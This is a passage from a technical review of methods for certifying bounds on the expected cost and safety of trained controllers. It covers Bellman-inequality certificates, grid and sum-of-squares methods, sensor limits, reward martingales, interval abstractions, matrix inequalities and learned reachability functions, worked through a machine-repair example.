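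With the exact algorithm, producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as the ordinary calculation, and with two-sided iteration it usually took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than 10 million usually timed out. The verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. An independent check of a moderately sized model therefore takes little time compared with training a controller.

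### Continuous states

When a state such as a vehicle's position is continuous, a common approach is to divide the states into cells and solve the resulting finite model. Let $\hat J$ be its solution, with one value per cell, and suppose that at every state in the original system the right-hand side of the Bellman equation differs from $\hat J$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\hat J(s)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ J^*(s)\ \le\ \hat J(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

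The proof turns the grid solution into certificates. Subtracting a constant $k$ from $\hat J$ lowers the left-hand side of the inequality by $k$ but the right-hand side by only $\gamma k$. The difference, $(1-\gamma)k$, offsets the error $\varepsilon$ when $k=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This gives the lower bound, and adding $k$ instead gives the upper bound.

For example, suppose a gauge measures wear from 0 to 1, the cost of a step rises by 4 per unit of wear, and each cell is 0.01 wide. The cost then varies by at most 0.04 within a cell. If the expected next value varies by at most 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049, and the bounds are 0.49 above and below the grid solution. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same variation, they would be 4.99 above and below. When commands are also continuous, the lower bound has to account for commands between those on the grid, while the upper bound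 needs only one good command in each state.

Tkachev and colleagues study the probability of reaching a goal without first leaving a safe region. They express it as an expected total cost, in which reaching the goal adds 1, so that results for additive costs apply. They report that grid methods can approximate this probability over a fixed number of steps to any precision if the transition probabilities vary continuously enough and the grid cells are small enough.

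The unlimited-time problem has no discount to make later steps negligible. Tkachev and colleagues instead require a number of steps $m$ and a probability $\beta<1$ such that, from any safe state and under any controller, the system is still in the safe region after $m$ steps with probability at most $\beta$. Stopping the calculation after $mn$ steps then causes an error of at most $\beta^n$. For example, if the probability of still being in the safe region after ten steps is at most one half, a calculation over 100 steps is accurate to within 0.001.

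The machine has no such $\beta$ if the safe region consists of Normal and Worn, because always repairing keeps it in those states forever. For systems with continuous transition probabilities and a closed, bounded safe region, they prove that the condition fails exactly when some controller can keep the system in part of the region with certainty. When it fails, they remove an area around that part from which the system reaches the goal with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and solve the problem on the rest of the region. This adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ if controllers that depend only on the present state are sufficient.

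Polynomials can avoid the grid. Suppose a vehicle is $x$ units from where it should be, a command $u$ moves it to $x+u$, and each step costs $x^2+u^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the function $1.5x^2$ is a lower certificate if the following expression is never negative:

$$x^2+u^2+0.9\times1.5\,(x+u)^2-1.5x^2=0.09\,(3x+5u)^2+0.04x^2+0.1u^2$$

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so the inequality holds for every position and command. The function is unbounded, but any run along which its discounted value doesn't shrink to zero has infinite cost anyway. For the upper bound, the command $u=-0.6x$ gives $1.36x^2+0.9\times1.6\,(0.4x)^2=1.5904x^2$, which is less than $1.6x^2$. The best cost from any position is therefore between $1.5x^2$ and $1.6x^2$.

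A computer can search for such functions by sum-of-squares programming. *Stability and Performance Verification of Optimization-based Controllers* (Korda and Jones, 2016) uses this method to bound the discounted cost of a single given controller. A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals $\beta(x)^\top Q\,\beta(x)$, where $\beta$ is a list of polynomials and $Q$ is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Searching for $Q$ and the certificate's coefficients is then a convex optimization problem. If the inequality only has to hold in part of the state space, the method can include the polynomial inequalities that describe that part. Treating the command as a free variable, as in the vehicle example, gives a bound for all controllers.

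A failed search doesn't prove that no certificate exists, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and a polynomial of higher degree might succeed. Grid accuracy improves more predictably as the cells shrink, but each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells.

### What the sensors allow

So far, we have assumed that the best controller can see the true state. A controller that relies on sensors can do no better, because a controller with the true state could simulate the sensor readings and take the same actions. The lower certificate of 13 therefore rules out a limit of 12 for any sensor. The upper certificate for all controllers still holds too. But a certificate that *some* controller meets a limit may depend on information that the sensors don't provide.

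Suppose the controller cannot tell Normal from Worn, although it knows that the machine starts in Normal. It can now order a repair in either state, and repairing a Normal machine costs 5 and leaves it Normal. A controller that sees the state would never use this extra option, so its best expected cost is still 13.30. Without a wear sensor, the controller knows only how long ago the last repair was, so all it can choose is how often to repair:

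| Repair on every | Expected cost from Normal |
|---|---|
| 2nd step | 28.95 |
| 3rd step | 26.22 |
| 4th step | 27.00 |
| 5th step | 28.46 |

Without a wear sensor, the lowest expected cost any controller can achieve is 26.22, which is above the limit of 15. More training therefore can't meet the limit, but a better sensor could, because the limit is achievable with full observation.

Such exact calculations become difficult when a controller has to combine many noisy readings. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) instead gives an upper bound on the expected reward of any controller with a given sensor, which is equivalent to a lower bound on expected cost.

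For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, let $q$ be the best expected reward without a sensor, and let $I$ be the mutual information between the reading and the state, which measures how much the reading reveals. The best expected reward with the sensor is at most the largest $p$ that satisfies

$$p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le I$$

If the readings had no connection to the state, no controller could have an expected reward above $q$. The amount of information the real readings carry about the state limits how far they can raise this maximum. For example, suppose a machine is equally likely to be Normal or Worn, and the controller gets a reward of 1 for correctly naming the state. Without a sensor, $q=0.5$. With a sensor that is right 80 percent of the time, $I=0.193$ and the bound is 0.8. A controller reaches this bound by always naming the state the sensor indicates.

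When a controller makes several decisions in a row, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound backward in time for every possible sequence of actions. Their method therefore needs a finite set of actions and a fixed number of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal without entering lava. With a sensor that revealed nothing, the upper bound on total reward over five steps was 3.5. The robot could earn 3.425 by going left, right and right without using the sensor, so the bound was nearly exact. For complicated sensors, they estimate the quantities the bound needs by sampling, so it holds only with a stated level of confidence.

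The method can also compare sensors. If a controller using one sensor achieves a higher reward than the bound for another sensor, the first sensor is better for that task, no matter which controller the other uses. Engineers could use this to choose between sensors before building a controller for each.

### Limits on two costs

An operator may set two cost limits that a controller can meet separately but not together. Suppose the operator allows at most 0.5 expected repairs and 0.1 expected failures, both discounted at 0.9 and counted from Normal. Always repairing meets the failure limit, with 0.826 repairs and no failures. Never repairing meets the repair limit, but gives 0.305 failures.

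To test them together, charge 1 for each repair, 2.8 for each failure and nothing else. For these charges, (0.8, 1.7, 2.8) is a lower certificate:

| State and action | Value | One-step charge plus discounted next value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | 0.801 |
| Worn, repair | 1.7 | 1.72 |
| Worn, continue | 1.7 | 1.728 |
| Failed | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Every controller therefore satisfies

$$\text{repairs}+2.8\times\text{failures}\ge0.8$$

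The weighted sum of the two limits is only 0.5 + 2.8 × 0.1 = 0.78, so no controller can meet both. With 0.1 failures, the smallest achievable number of repairs is 0.555, which is above the limit of 0.5.

The frontier consists of the achievable pairs from which neither cost can fall without the other rising. For the machine, it is again the straight line between always repairing and never repairing. The trained controller is on this line, with 0.805 repairs and 0.0076 failures. In any finite discounted model, the set of achievable pairs is convex because a controller can be chosen at random at the start of a run. Therefore, if no controller can meet a pair of limits, some choice of charges gives a certificate that proves it.

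## Bounding the expected cost of the trained controller

The trained controller may exceed a cost limit even when some other controller can meet it. To bound the trained controller's expected cost, we use the same inequalities as before, but average them over the actions it takes instead of requiring them for every action.

For the machine, the values (14.5, 19, 100) for Normal, Worn and Failed are an upper certificate for the trained controller, so its expected cost from Normal is at most 14.5. In Normal,

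$$1+0.9\,(0.9\times14.5+0.1\times19)=14.455\le14.5$$

In Worn, weighting the two actions by 0.95 and 0.05 gives

$$0.95\,(5+0.9\times14.5)+0.05\,\big(1+0.9\,(0.2\times100+0.8\times19)\big)=17.148+1.634=18.782\le19$$

In Failed, both sides are 100. The bound of 14.5 is 0.59 above the true cost of 13.91, but the operator only needs a bound below 15. The values (13.5, 17.5, 100) are a lower certificate for this controller, with next values of 13.51 and 17.87, so its cost is at least 13.5.

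The upper values do not bound the cost of every controller. If the controller always continued in Worn, the right-hand side for that state would be 32.68, far above 19. If it continues with probability $p$, the condition is $18.05\,(1-p)+32.68\,p\le19$, which holds for $p$ up to about 6.5 percent. The same certificate therefore works for a network whose exact $p$ is unknown, provided someone can prove that $p$ never exceeds this limit.

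If a controller breaks the limit, a search for an upper certificate below 15 cannot succeed, but a lower certificate can prove the violation. For example, a controller that continues 20 percent of the time has an expected cost of 15.92. The values (15.5, 21.8, 100) are a lower certificate for it because the next values, 15.517 and 22.10, are higher than the first two, so its expected cost is at least 15.5. If neither search succeeds, the engineer still doesn't know whether the controller meets the limit.

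### Reward martingales

Zhi and colleagues present their certificates, called reward martingales, as the first method for bounding the expected total reward of a neural controller that receives noisy sensor readings. They assume that the system's dynamics are known and deterministic, so all randomness comes from the sensors.

Noise makes even a network with fixed responses behave randomly. Suppose a controller repairs the machine whenever a wear gauge reads above 0.5, and the gauge's error is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. At a true wear of 0.59, the reading is between 0.49 and 0.69, so the controller lets the machine continue with probability 0.05.

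Zhi and colleagues add up rewards without discounting until the run reaches a terminal state. Written for costs, their conditions on a function $U$ of the state are

$$U(s)\ge c(s)+\mathbb E[U(s')]\quad\text{before the run ends},\qquad K\le U(s)\le K'\quad\text{in terminal states}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The expected cost from $s_0$ is then at most $U(s_0)-K$. Reversing the first inequality gives a lower bound of $U(s_0)-K'$. Because the paper uses rewards, it calls the function that bounds cost from above a lower reward submartingale, and the one that bounds cost from below an upper reward supermartingale. A supermartingale never rises on average, and a submartingale never falls on average.

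To prove the upper bound, let $Y_n$ be the total cost of the first $n$ steps plus $U(s_n)$. It starts at $U(s_0)$ and never rises on average, because each step adds its cost but reduces $U$ by at least that much on average. When the run ends at time $T$, $Y_T$ is the total cost plus a terminal value of at least $K$. The expected cost is therefore at most $U(s_0)-K$.

This proof compares $Y$ at the start with $Y$ at a random end time, which requires the optional stopping theorem. The theorem applies if the expected end time is finite and the change in $Y$ in one step is bounded. The bound is needed because a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss always finishes 1 ahead, even though each fair toss has an average gain of zero and the first win takes two tosses on average. Zhi and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming a closed and bounded set of states, on which a network's output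 is also bounded.

They check termination first, using an existing method that looks for a function like the one with values 1,060 and 1,050 for the worn machine. Without this check, a false bound like the one for the parked machine could satisfy the inequalities.

In an undiscounted problem, small slacks in the inequalities add up. For the trained controller, the values (1,545, 1,535, 100), with zero after the run ends, are an upper certificate for the undiscounted cost. The inequality for Normal holds with equality, and the one for Worn has a slack of only 0.05. But the machine spends an average of 100 steps in Worn before it fails, so the bound is 5 above the true cost of 1,540.

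### Training and checking a certificate

Zhi and colleagues use a second neural network as the function $U$. They find it by alternating between training and checking:

1. Place a grid of points over the system's states.
2. Train the network to reduce violations of the conditions at those points, estimating expected next values from sampled noise.
3. Check the conditions with guaranteed bounds in place of the samples.
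4. If the check fails, add the points where it failed, make the grid finer and return to training.

The proof depends only on the check, so errors in the sampled estimates can waste time but cannot produce a false certificate.

A valid certificate can be too loose to be useful, so training also pushes the bound towards a target. Zhi and colleagues set the targets 0.1 beyond the best and worst total rewards in 200 simulated runs. Bounds trained without these targets were visibly looser. But the best and worst single runs can be far from the average, so an operator with a fixed limit could use that limit as the target instead.

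The check has to cover the states between grid points. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Write $L_U$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ for the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. If a state is within $\tau$ of a grid point, the values of $U$ at the two differ by at most $\tau L_U$. Their next states differ by at most $\tau L_f(1+L_\pi)$, because both the states and the commands may differ, and $U$ multiplies that difference by at most $L_U$. At each grid point $\tilde s$, the check therefore requires

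$$\mathbb E[U(\tilde s')]\le U(\tilde s)-c_{\max}-\tau L_U\big(1+L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of any step.

For example, with $\tau=0.02$, $L_U=5$, $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=3$, the margin is 0.5 per step. Over 200 steps, this margin could add 100 to the bound. A finer grid reduces the margin but has more points to check.

A controller that switches between discrete commands has no finite $L_\pi$, because an arbitrarily small change in the reading can switch the command. Two of the four test tasks used such controllers. Noise can make the probability of each command change gradually with the true state, but the published proof does not use this.

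The check also replaces the cost of every state with $c_{\max}$. In the paper's terms, it uses the largest reward for an upper bound and the smallest for a lower bound. The certificate must therefore fall by at least $c_{\max}$ per step on average, so the bound is at least $c_{\max}$ times the expected number of steps. For the worn machine, this is 100 × 1,061 = 106,100, although the true cost is 1,540. Even if we count the cost of failure separately, so that the largest remaining cost is 5 for a repair, the bound is at least 5 × 1,060 + 100 = 5,400.

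The substitution loses nothing when every step has the same reward, as in the standard versions of CartPole and MountainCar, two of the test tasks. For other systems, the proof would work equally well with the largest cost near each grid point. The substitution does have the benefit of covering commands both with and without noise. Zhi and colleagues define the condition using the reward for the command without noise, although the noise can change the command and hence the reward.

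The expected next value is the other difficult part of the check. For a network trained on continuous states, Zhi and colleagues divide the possible noise into ten cells and use interval arithmetic to track the range of inputs in each cell through the networks. For a controller trained on a finite set of cells, with one command per cell, they calculate the probability that noise moves the reading into each cell. The expected next value is then a weighted sum, as in the gauge example.

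Zhi and colleagues tested the method on four control tasks. CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has four state variables. MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley, has two, as do the benchmarks B1 and B2. The controllers had two or three layers of 100 to 300 units. For each starting state, the certified bounds enclosed the average of 200 simulated runs. The gap between the bounds varied with the task, the controller and the noise, but in MountainCar it showed no clear trend as the noise increased.

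Finding one certificate took 1,310 to 2,302 seconds for CartPole and 546 to 1,225 seconds for B1. The tables don't give a unit, but it must be seconds because the time limit was 60 minutes and the longest finished run is listed as 3,484. The certificate needed for a cost limit took longer to find than the opposite one in all eight comparisons. Controllers with one command per cell were usually faster to verify, by up to 35 percent.

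A finer starting grid could save time by avoiding repeated rounds of training. For MountainCar, a spacing of 0.014 took three rounds and 3,484 seconds, while a spacing of 0.01 took one round and 1,240 seconds. The other three tasks timed out with a starting spacing of 0.04 but finished with 0.02.

Zhi and colleagues also give a tail bound on the probability that a run's total reward passes a threshold beyond the certified range. The bound is a constant plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the square of the threshold. The proof sets aside runs longer than $n$ steps, which are rare, then bounds the change in $Y$ over a remaining run by its change in the first step alone. This inference is not valid in general. If a gambler wins or loses 1 on each of ten fair tosses, the first toss changes the total by only 1, but the total after ten tosses is 6 or more in 5.5 percent of cases.

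A valid version applies Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof already uses, to all $n$ steps. If $C$ is the cost of a run, and zero and every possible one-step change in $Y$ lie in a range of width $w$, then for any $\lambda>0$

$$\mathbb P\big(C\ge U(s_0)-K+\lambda\big)\le\mathbb P(T>n)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\lambda^2}{n\,w^2}\Big)$$

For the ten tosses, this gives 16.5 percent. The original tail bounds contained the simulated frequencies in the experiments, but that does not correct the error in the proof.

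### Abstracting the network and its environment

Another approach replaces the network and the system it controls with a finite model whose behaviour includes theirs. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) does this for networks that choose at random among a few actions, in an environment with known deterministic dynamics. The finite model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval.

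Each state of this model is a region of the original state space. To find the range of action probabilities within a region, Bacci and Parker first bound the network's raw outputs. A hidden unit with ReLU activation outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. A yes-or-no variable for each unit can represent this choice, so an optimization program can find the largest and smallest values of each output over the region.

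The network turns its outputs into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing by the sum. The probability of an action is highest when its own output is as large as possible and the others are as small as possible. Suppose that, over a region of worn states, the output for "continue" is between −3 and −2.5 and the output for "repair" is between 0 and 0.2. Then

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{0.2}}=0.039\ \le\ p\ \le\ \frac{e^{-2.5}}{e^{-2.5}+e^{0}}=0.076$$

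If the interval is too wide, Bacci and Parker split the region and repeat the calculation. They then compute, for each part and each action, a region containing every possible next state. To solve the finished model, they choose the least favorable part of the region and the least favorable probabilities within the intervals at every step.

The result is an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, not on expected cost, because Bacci and Parker define no rewards. The operator could put this bound into the formula from the earlier section on failure probabilities, but for the worn machine, even the exact probability over fifty steps gave a cost bound of only 31.7.

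The same construction could bound expected cost if each region also had a largest cost. In the example, the controller in the interval with the highest expected cost always continues with probability 0.076. Its expected cost of 14.23 is within the limit. The calculation would also have to cover enough steps, because if each later step costs at most 5 and $\gamma=0.9$, the steps after the first twenty can still add 6.1 to the bound.

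Bacci and Parker tested three tasks with two to four state variables and networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The horizons were usually the longest they could verify within three hours:

| Task | Steps | Bounds on failure probability | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, larger set of starting states | 20 | 0 to 0.63 | 30 to 111 |
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 | 29 to 176 |
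| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 to 71 |

The wide ranges come from the abstraction. For the ball, rectangular regions gave a bound of 0.63 and octagonal regions gave a bound of zero, and each calculation took about half an hour. The bound of 0.63 would therefore have been a poor reason to reject the controller. Part of the error came from merging new regions into larger ones already in the model. Without merging, the bound for rectangular regions fell to 0.006, but the calculation took 91 minutes.

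More flexible shapes did not always help. In the driving task, regions with specially chosen directions gave bounds of up to 0.53, possibly because they grouped large areas that eventually overlapped unsafe states. For the pendulum, attempts with other shapes or narrower probability intervals timed out.

### Matrix inequalities for linear systems

If the system is linear and its costs are quadratic, a computer can search for a certificate without a grid. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) uses this approach for a state $x$ that follows $x'=Ax+Bu$ under the command $u$. The cost of a step is $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight deviations and commands. The certificate has the form $x^\top Px$.

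Their controllers are implicit networks, whose hidden values $\eta$ solve an equation instead of being computed layer by layer:

$$\eta=\varphi(W\eta+Ly),\qquad u=Ky+V\eta$$

Here $y$ is the sensor reading, which depends linearly on $x$. The function $\varphi$ is the activation function, and the other letters are matrices obtained by training. An ordinary layered network is a special case. In general, the equation could have no solution or several. For common activations such as ReLU, it has exactly one solution if the absolute values in each row of $W$ add up to less than 1.

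Let $v$ be the state and hidden values stacked into one vector, and let $X$, $F$ and $G$ be the matrices that recover the present state, the next state and the command from it. The certificate is valid if

$$\gamma F^\top PF-X^\top PX+X^\top QX+G^\top RG+M_\Lambda\preceq0$$

The symbol $\preceq0$ means that multiplying the matrix by any vector $v$ on both sides gives a number no greater than zero. The terms then have these meanings:

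| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| $\gamma F^\top PF$ | the discounted certificate value in the next state |
| $-X^\top PX$ | minus the certificate value in the present state |
| $X^\top QX$ | the cost of the present state |
| $G^\top RG$ | the cost of the command |
| $M_\Lambda$ | a number that is at least zero for any hidden values the network can produce |

Since the last contribution cannot be negative, the other four add up to at most zero. This is the inequality for an upper certificate, so the discounted cost from $x_0$ is at most $x_0^\top Px_0$. If the starting state is random and $S_0$ is the average of $x_0x_0^\top$, the expected cost is at most the trace of $PS_0$. The expectation is over the starting state only, because the runs are otherwise deterministic.

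The matrix $M_\Lambda$ represents the activation function through constraints that keep each unit's output between two straight lines through the origin, such as $y = 0$ and $y = x$ for ReLU. The solver chooses the constraint weights $\Lambda$ together with $P$. Any other activation function between the same lines satisfies the same constraints, so the bound must also cover controllers other than the trained one.

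A vehicle with one state variable illustrates the resulting loss. Let $x'=x+u$, let each step cost $x^2+u^2$, and let $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose we know only that the controller's command is between $-0.5x$ and $-0.7x$. With the function $1.63x^2$, the right-hand side is $1.617x^2$ at one end of the range, $1.622x^2$ at the other, and no larger in between. The function is therefore an upper certificate. If the controller always used $-0.6x$, its actual cost would be $1.589x^2$.

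Random pushes with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the state, would add $\gamma P\sigma^2/(1-\gamma)$ to this bound. A variance of 0.01 would add 0.147. Calafiore and El Ghaoui leave disturbances to future work.

The example controller has two hidden units and controls the system $x'=1.2x+u$, with a cost of $x^2+0.05u^2$ per step and a discount factor of 0.98. Its certificate bounds the cost at $1.3006x_0^2$, 21 percent above the exact cost of $1.0744x_0^2$. The example shows that the inequality works for hidden units that depend on one another, but this controller's command equals $-1.22x$, so a linear controller would do the same.

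The search for $P$ and $\Lambda$ is convex when the network matrices are fixed, but not when the search includes the network too. Calafiore and El Ghaoui therefore train the network first, then check it, and retrain with a penalty if the check fails. They do not guarantee that this process will succeed.

They also prove that a neural controller can have a lower cost than any linear one when commands are limited. Their system is $x'=1.5x+u$ with $|u|\le1$ and a starting state spread evenly between −1 and 1. The cost is the discounted sum of $x^2$. They compare a network that implements $u=-1.5x$, cut off at −1 and 1, with all linear controllers that respect the limit, including those with a finite memory:

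$$\text{network: }\frac13+\frac{\gamma}{36},\qquad\text{any linear controller: at least }\frac13+\frac{\gamma}{12}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, these are 0.358 and 0.408. A linear controller's first command is $d+kx_0$. Its slope must satisfy $|k|\le 1$ to stay within the limit from every starting state, so the next state is at best $0.5x_0$. The network can use a slope of 1.5 near zero, which brings the state to zero in one step, and it needs two steps from farther away. At $\gamma=0.9$, the network keeps its advantage with a penalty on commands of up to about 0.18 per unit of $u^2$.

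The proof calculates the network's cost directly, without the matrix inequality. At this discount factor, no quadratic function could bound the cost from every state, because a state beyond 2 grows without limit regardless of the command. The network's weights were chosen by hand, so the result is about what a network can represent, not what training will produce.

For a system with two state variables, Calafiore and El Ghaoui report a cost of 1.36 for a similar controller and 3.35 for the best linear one they found. Neither figure is certified, because the first is an average over 200,000 simulated starting states and the second comes from a search that may have missed a better controller.

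### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often produces an estimate of the controller's value function along with the controller. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) investigate when such a function can prove that a controller satisfies a requirement with probability 1. They study requirements on infinite runs, such as reaching a certain area and never entering a dangerous one.

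These requirements are expressed as pairs of sets of states, $A$ and $B$. A run satisfies a pair if it visits $B$ infinitely often whenever it visits $A$ infinitely often. A certificate is a non-negative function that falls on average by at least a fixed amount in states in $A$ but not $B$, never rises on average in states outside both sets, and may rise in $B$. If a run kept visiting $A$ without ever returning to $B$, the function would have to fall below zero.

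Abate and colleagues prove that if a controller satisfies the requirement with probability 1, such a certificate can be derived from its value function under a suitable reward. One such reward is 1 in $B$ and in states from which the run will never visit $A$ or $B$ again, and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the value function from its maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, then gives the certificate. The theorem also requires a single upper bound, valid for every state in $A$, on the expected time to reach the rewarded states.

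For example, suppose a controller always repairs a Worn machine, and the machine must return to Normal infinitely often. With a reward of 1 in Normal and $\gamma=0.9$, the value is 9.17 in Normal and 8.26 in Worn. Subtracting these from 10 gives 0.83 and 1.74. From Worn, this difference falls from 1.74 to 0.83 in one step, which proves that the machine keeps returning to Normal.

That reward design requires knowing which states the controller can never leave. A second design avoids this by rewarding visits to $B$, penalizing visits to $A$ outside $B$, and discounting only in those states. It needs a limit on the expected number of penalized visits.

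The tests covered eight requirements on a 20 × 20 grid with random slips. For each requirement, Abate and colleagues compared a controller that satisfied it with probability 1 against one that did not. They computed the value functions exactly. All the certificates for the satisfying controllers passed and all those for the others failed, in agreement with a separate model checker. Abate and colleagues leave continuous states and neural approximations to future work.

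These certificates do not bound the operator's cost, because the rewards come from the requirement, not the price list. The values 0.83 and 1.74 would be the same if a repair cost 500 instead of 5. Conversely, the trained controller's expected cost is within the limit, but it eventually fails with probability 1, so no certificate could prove that it never fails.

A value function learned from the operator's own costs can give a cost bound if its one-step errors are small. Suppose training gives estimates of (13.8, 18.4, 100). The right-hand side is 13.834 in Normal, so the estimate there is 0.034 too low to be an upper certificate. The inequality holds in Worn, where the right-hand side is 18.16. Adding 0.034/(1 − 0.9) = 0.34 to all three values corrects this and proves a cost of at most 14.14 from Normal. For a neural network, the hard part is still bounding the one-step error in every state.

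### Comparing the methods

| Method | Systems covered | Quantity bounded | Size tested | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward martingales (Zhi and colleagues) | known deterministic dynamics, noisy readings, runs that end | expected total reward, from above and below | 2 to 4 state variables | timeout at 60 minutes; loose bound if costs differ between steps |
| Interval abstraction (Bacci and Parker) | known deterministic dynamics, random choice among a few actions | probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, from above | 2 to 4 state variables, 6 to 20 steps, up to 24,184 abstract states | timeout at 3 hours; loose bound from coarse regions |
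| Matrix inequalities (Calafiore and El Ghaoui) | linear dynamics without disturbances | discounted quadratic cost, from above | 1 state variable and 2 hidden units | no valid matrix, especially for unstable systems with limited commands |
| Value functions as supermartingales (Abate and colleagues) | random dynamics, including continuous states in theory | no cost; proves a requirement holds with probability 1 | 400 grid cells | approximation errors can invalidate the certificate |

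None of these tests combined a neural controller with random dynamics and costs as uneven as the machine's. Reward martingales need the fewest changes to cover that case. The stopping argument also works for random dynamics if the expectation includes them. Zhi and colleagues leave that extension to future work. The check would have to use local costs instead of the largest cost. Adding a discount would remove the need to prove termination and limit the effect of slack in the inequalities. At $\gamma=0.9$, a slack of 0.5 per step adds at most 5 to the bound, however long the run.

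## Systems too large for exact computation

A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million cells for a system with three state variables and a trillion for one with six. Storing one eight-byte number per cell of the six-variable grid takes 8 terabytes, and a computer that updates a billion cells per second needs about 17 minutes for one round of value iteration. Two racing drones have twelve state variables, three for position and three for velocity per drone, so one round would take the same computer about 32 million years. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at six dimensions.

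When a system is too large for a grid, engineers can train a neural network instead, but the network comes without a guarantee. They can also test a random sample of states, which leaves some states untested, or use the system's equations to compute how whole sets of states evolve, which produces sets that are larger than necessary.

### Learned value functions

A network with a few thousand weights can represent a function of many variables. Ganai and colleagues list learned reachability functions for systems with up to 112 state variables. Most of these functions describe safety rather than cost. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, that is positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin over a run when the controller keeps that margin as large as possible:

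$$V(s)=\min\big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}$$

Repeated substitution can fail here because the equation can have many solutions. For a vehicle that stands still forever with a margin of 1, the equation becomes $V=\min\{1,V\}$, which holds for any number up to 1. Substitution that starts at −5 stays there and rejects a safe state.

Discounting removes the extra solutions. One widely used version is

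$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}$$

Each round multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most $\gamma$, so the rounds converge to a single solution from any starting point. For the parked vehicle, this solution is 1.

However, discounting can move the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Suppose a system will unavoidably fail in $k$ steps, with a margin of 1 until then and −1 from then on. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is $1-2\gamma^k$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this is −0.06 six steps before the failure and 0.04 seven steps before it. A rule that treats positive values as safe would therefore accept this system seven or more steps before it fails. At $\gamma=0.99$, the rule would make the same error 69 or more steps before the failure.

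El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply future margins by a discount instead of mixing them with the present one. They develop the theory for reaching a target. For avoiding a forbidden area, their equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_u\min\Big\{\min_{0\le r\le\sigma}e^{-\lambda r}g(s_r),\ \ e^{-\lambda\sigma}\,V(s_\sigma)\Big\}$$

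where $s_r$ is the state after time $r$, $\lambda$ is the discount rate and $\sigma$ is how far each round looks ahead. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign, so an unavoidable failure with a margin of −1 at time $t$ gives a value of $-e^{-\lambda t}$ or lower, which is negative however late the failure comes. Each round shrinks differences by the factor $e^{-\lambda\sigma}$, which is 0.905 for the settings in their experiments, although their table lists 0.9512. They prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that this solution also satisfies the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

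The sign is now right, but the value can be tiny. With $\lambda=1$ per second, a failure ten seconds away gives a value of only −0.000045. A state from which the system can stay safe forever has a value of exactly zero, because the discounted margin shrinks towards zero over unlimited time. A network would have to distinguish these two values. The paper's test for reachable states, a value of at most zero, would also accept the safe state, so it needs a strict inequality when time is unlimited.

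El-Hajj and colleagues compared trained networks with grid solutions for two systems. In one, a controller accelerates a point along a line towards a target. In the other, a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and controls only how fast it turns, has to avoid a disc. The learned functions were close to the grid solutions, and for the car the boundaries of the safe region nearly coincided. The point can reach its target from everywhere, so there was no boundary to compare in that test. These systems have two and three state variables, so the tests support the equation but don't show that the method works on systems too large for a grid.

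### Learning sets instead of values

Fading values are less of a problem if the network only has to output yes or no. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts with all states that violate no constraint. Each round keeps only the states from which some action is certain to lead back into the current set. After $k$ rounds, the set contains the states from which a controller can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Under standard continuity assumptions, the sets shrink to the viability kernel. Every label is 0 or 1 in every round, so a failure fifty steps away produces as clear a label as one two steps away.

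Wang and Zhang's version learns from recorded runs, without a model of the system. A recorded step is a positive example if it breaks no constraint and ends in the previous set. In each round, a network estimates the probability of a positive example from each state, and they keep the states where this probability is at least 0.1. A state that the network wrongly removes can never return, so they also keep every state that was followed by $k$ safe steps in the recordings.

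They tested the method on a Dubins car avoiding a disc, using 200,000 recorded steps and a separate grid solution as the reference. They compared it with the equation of El-Hajj and colleagues, which used the car's exact dynamics, and with FISOR, an earlier method that uses a discounted recursion:

| Method | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
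| El-Hajj and colleagues | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

Wang and Zhang link FISOR's caution to a threshold of zero that doesn't match the true boundary. But the mixed recursion above accepts too many states rather than too few, so the caution may instead come from learning with randomly chosen steering.

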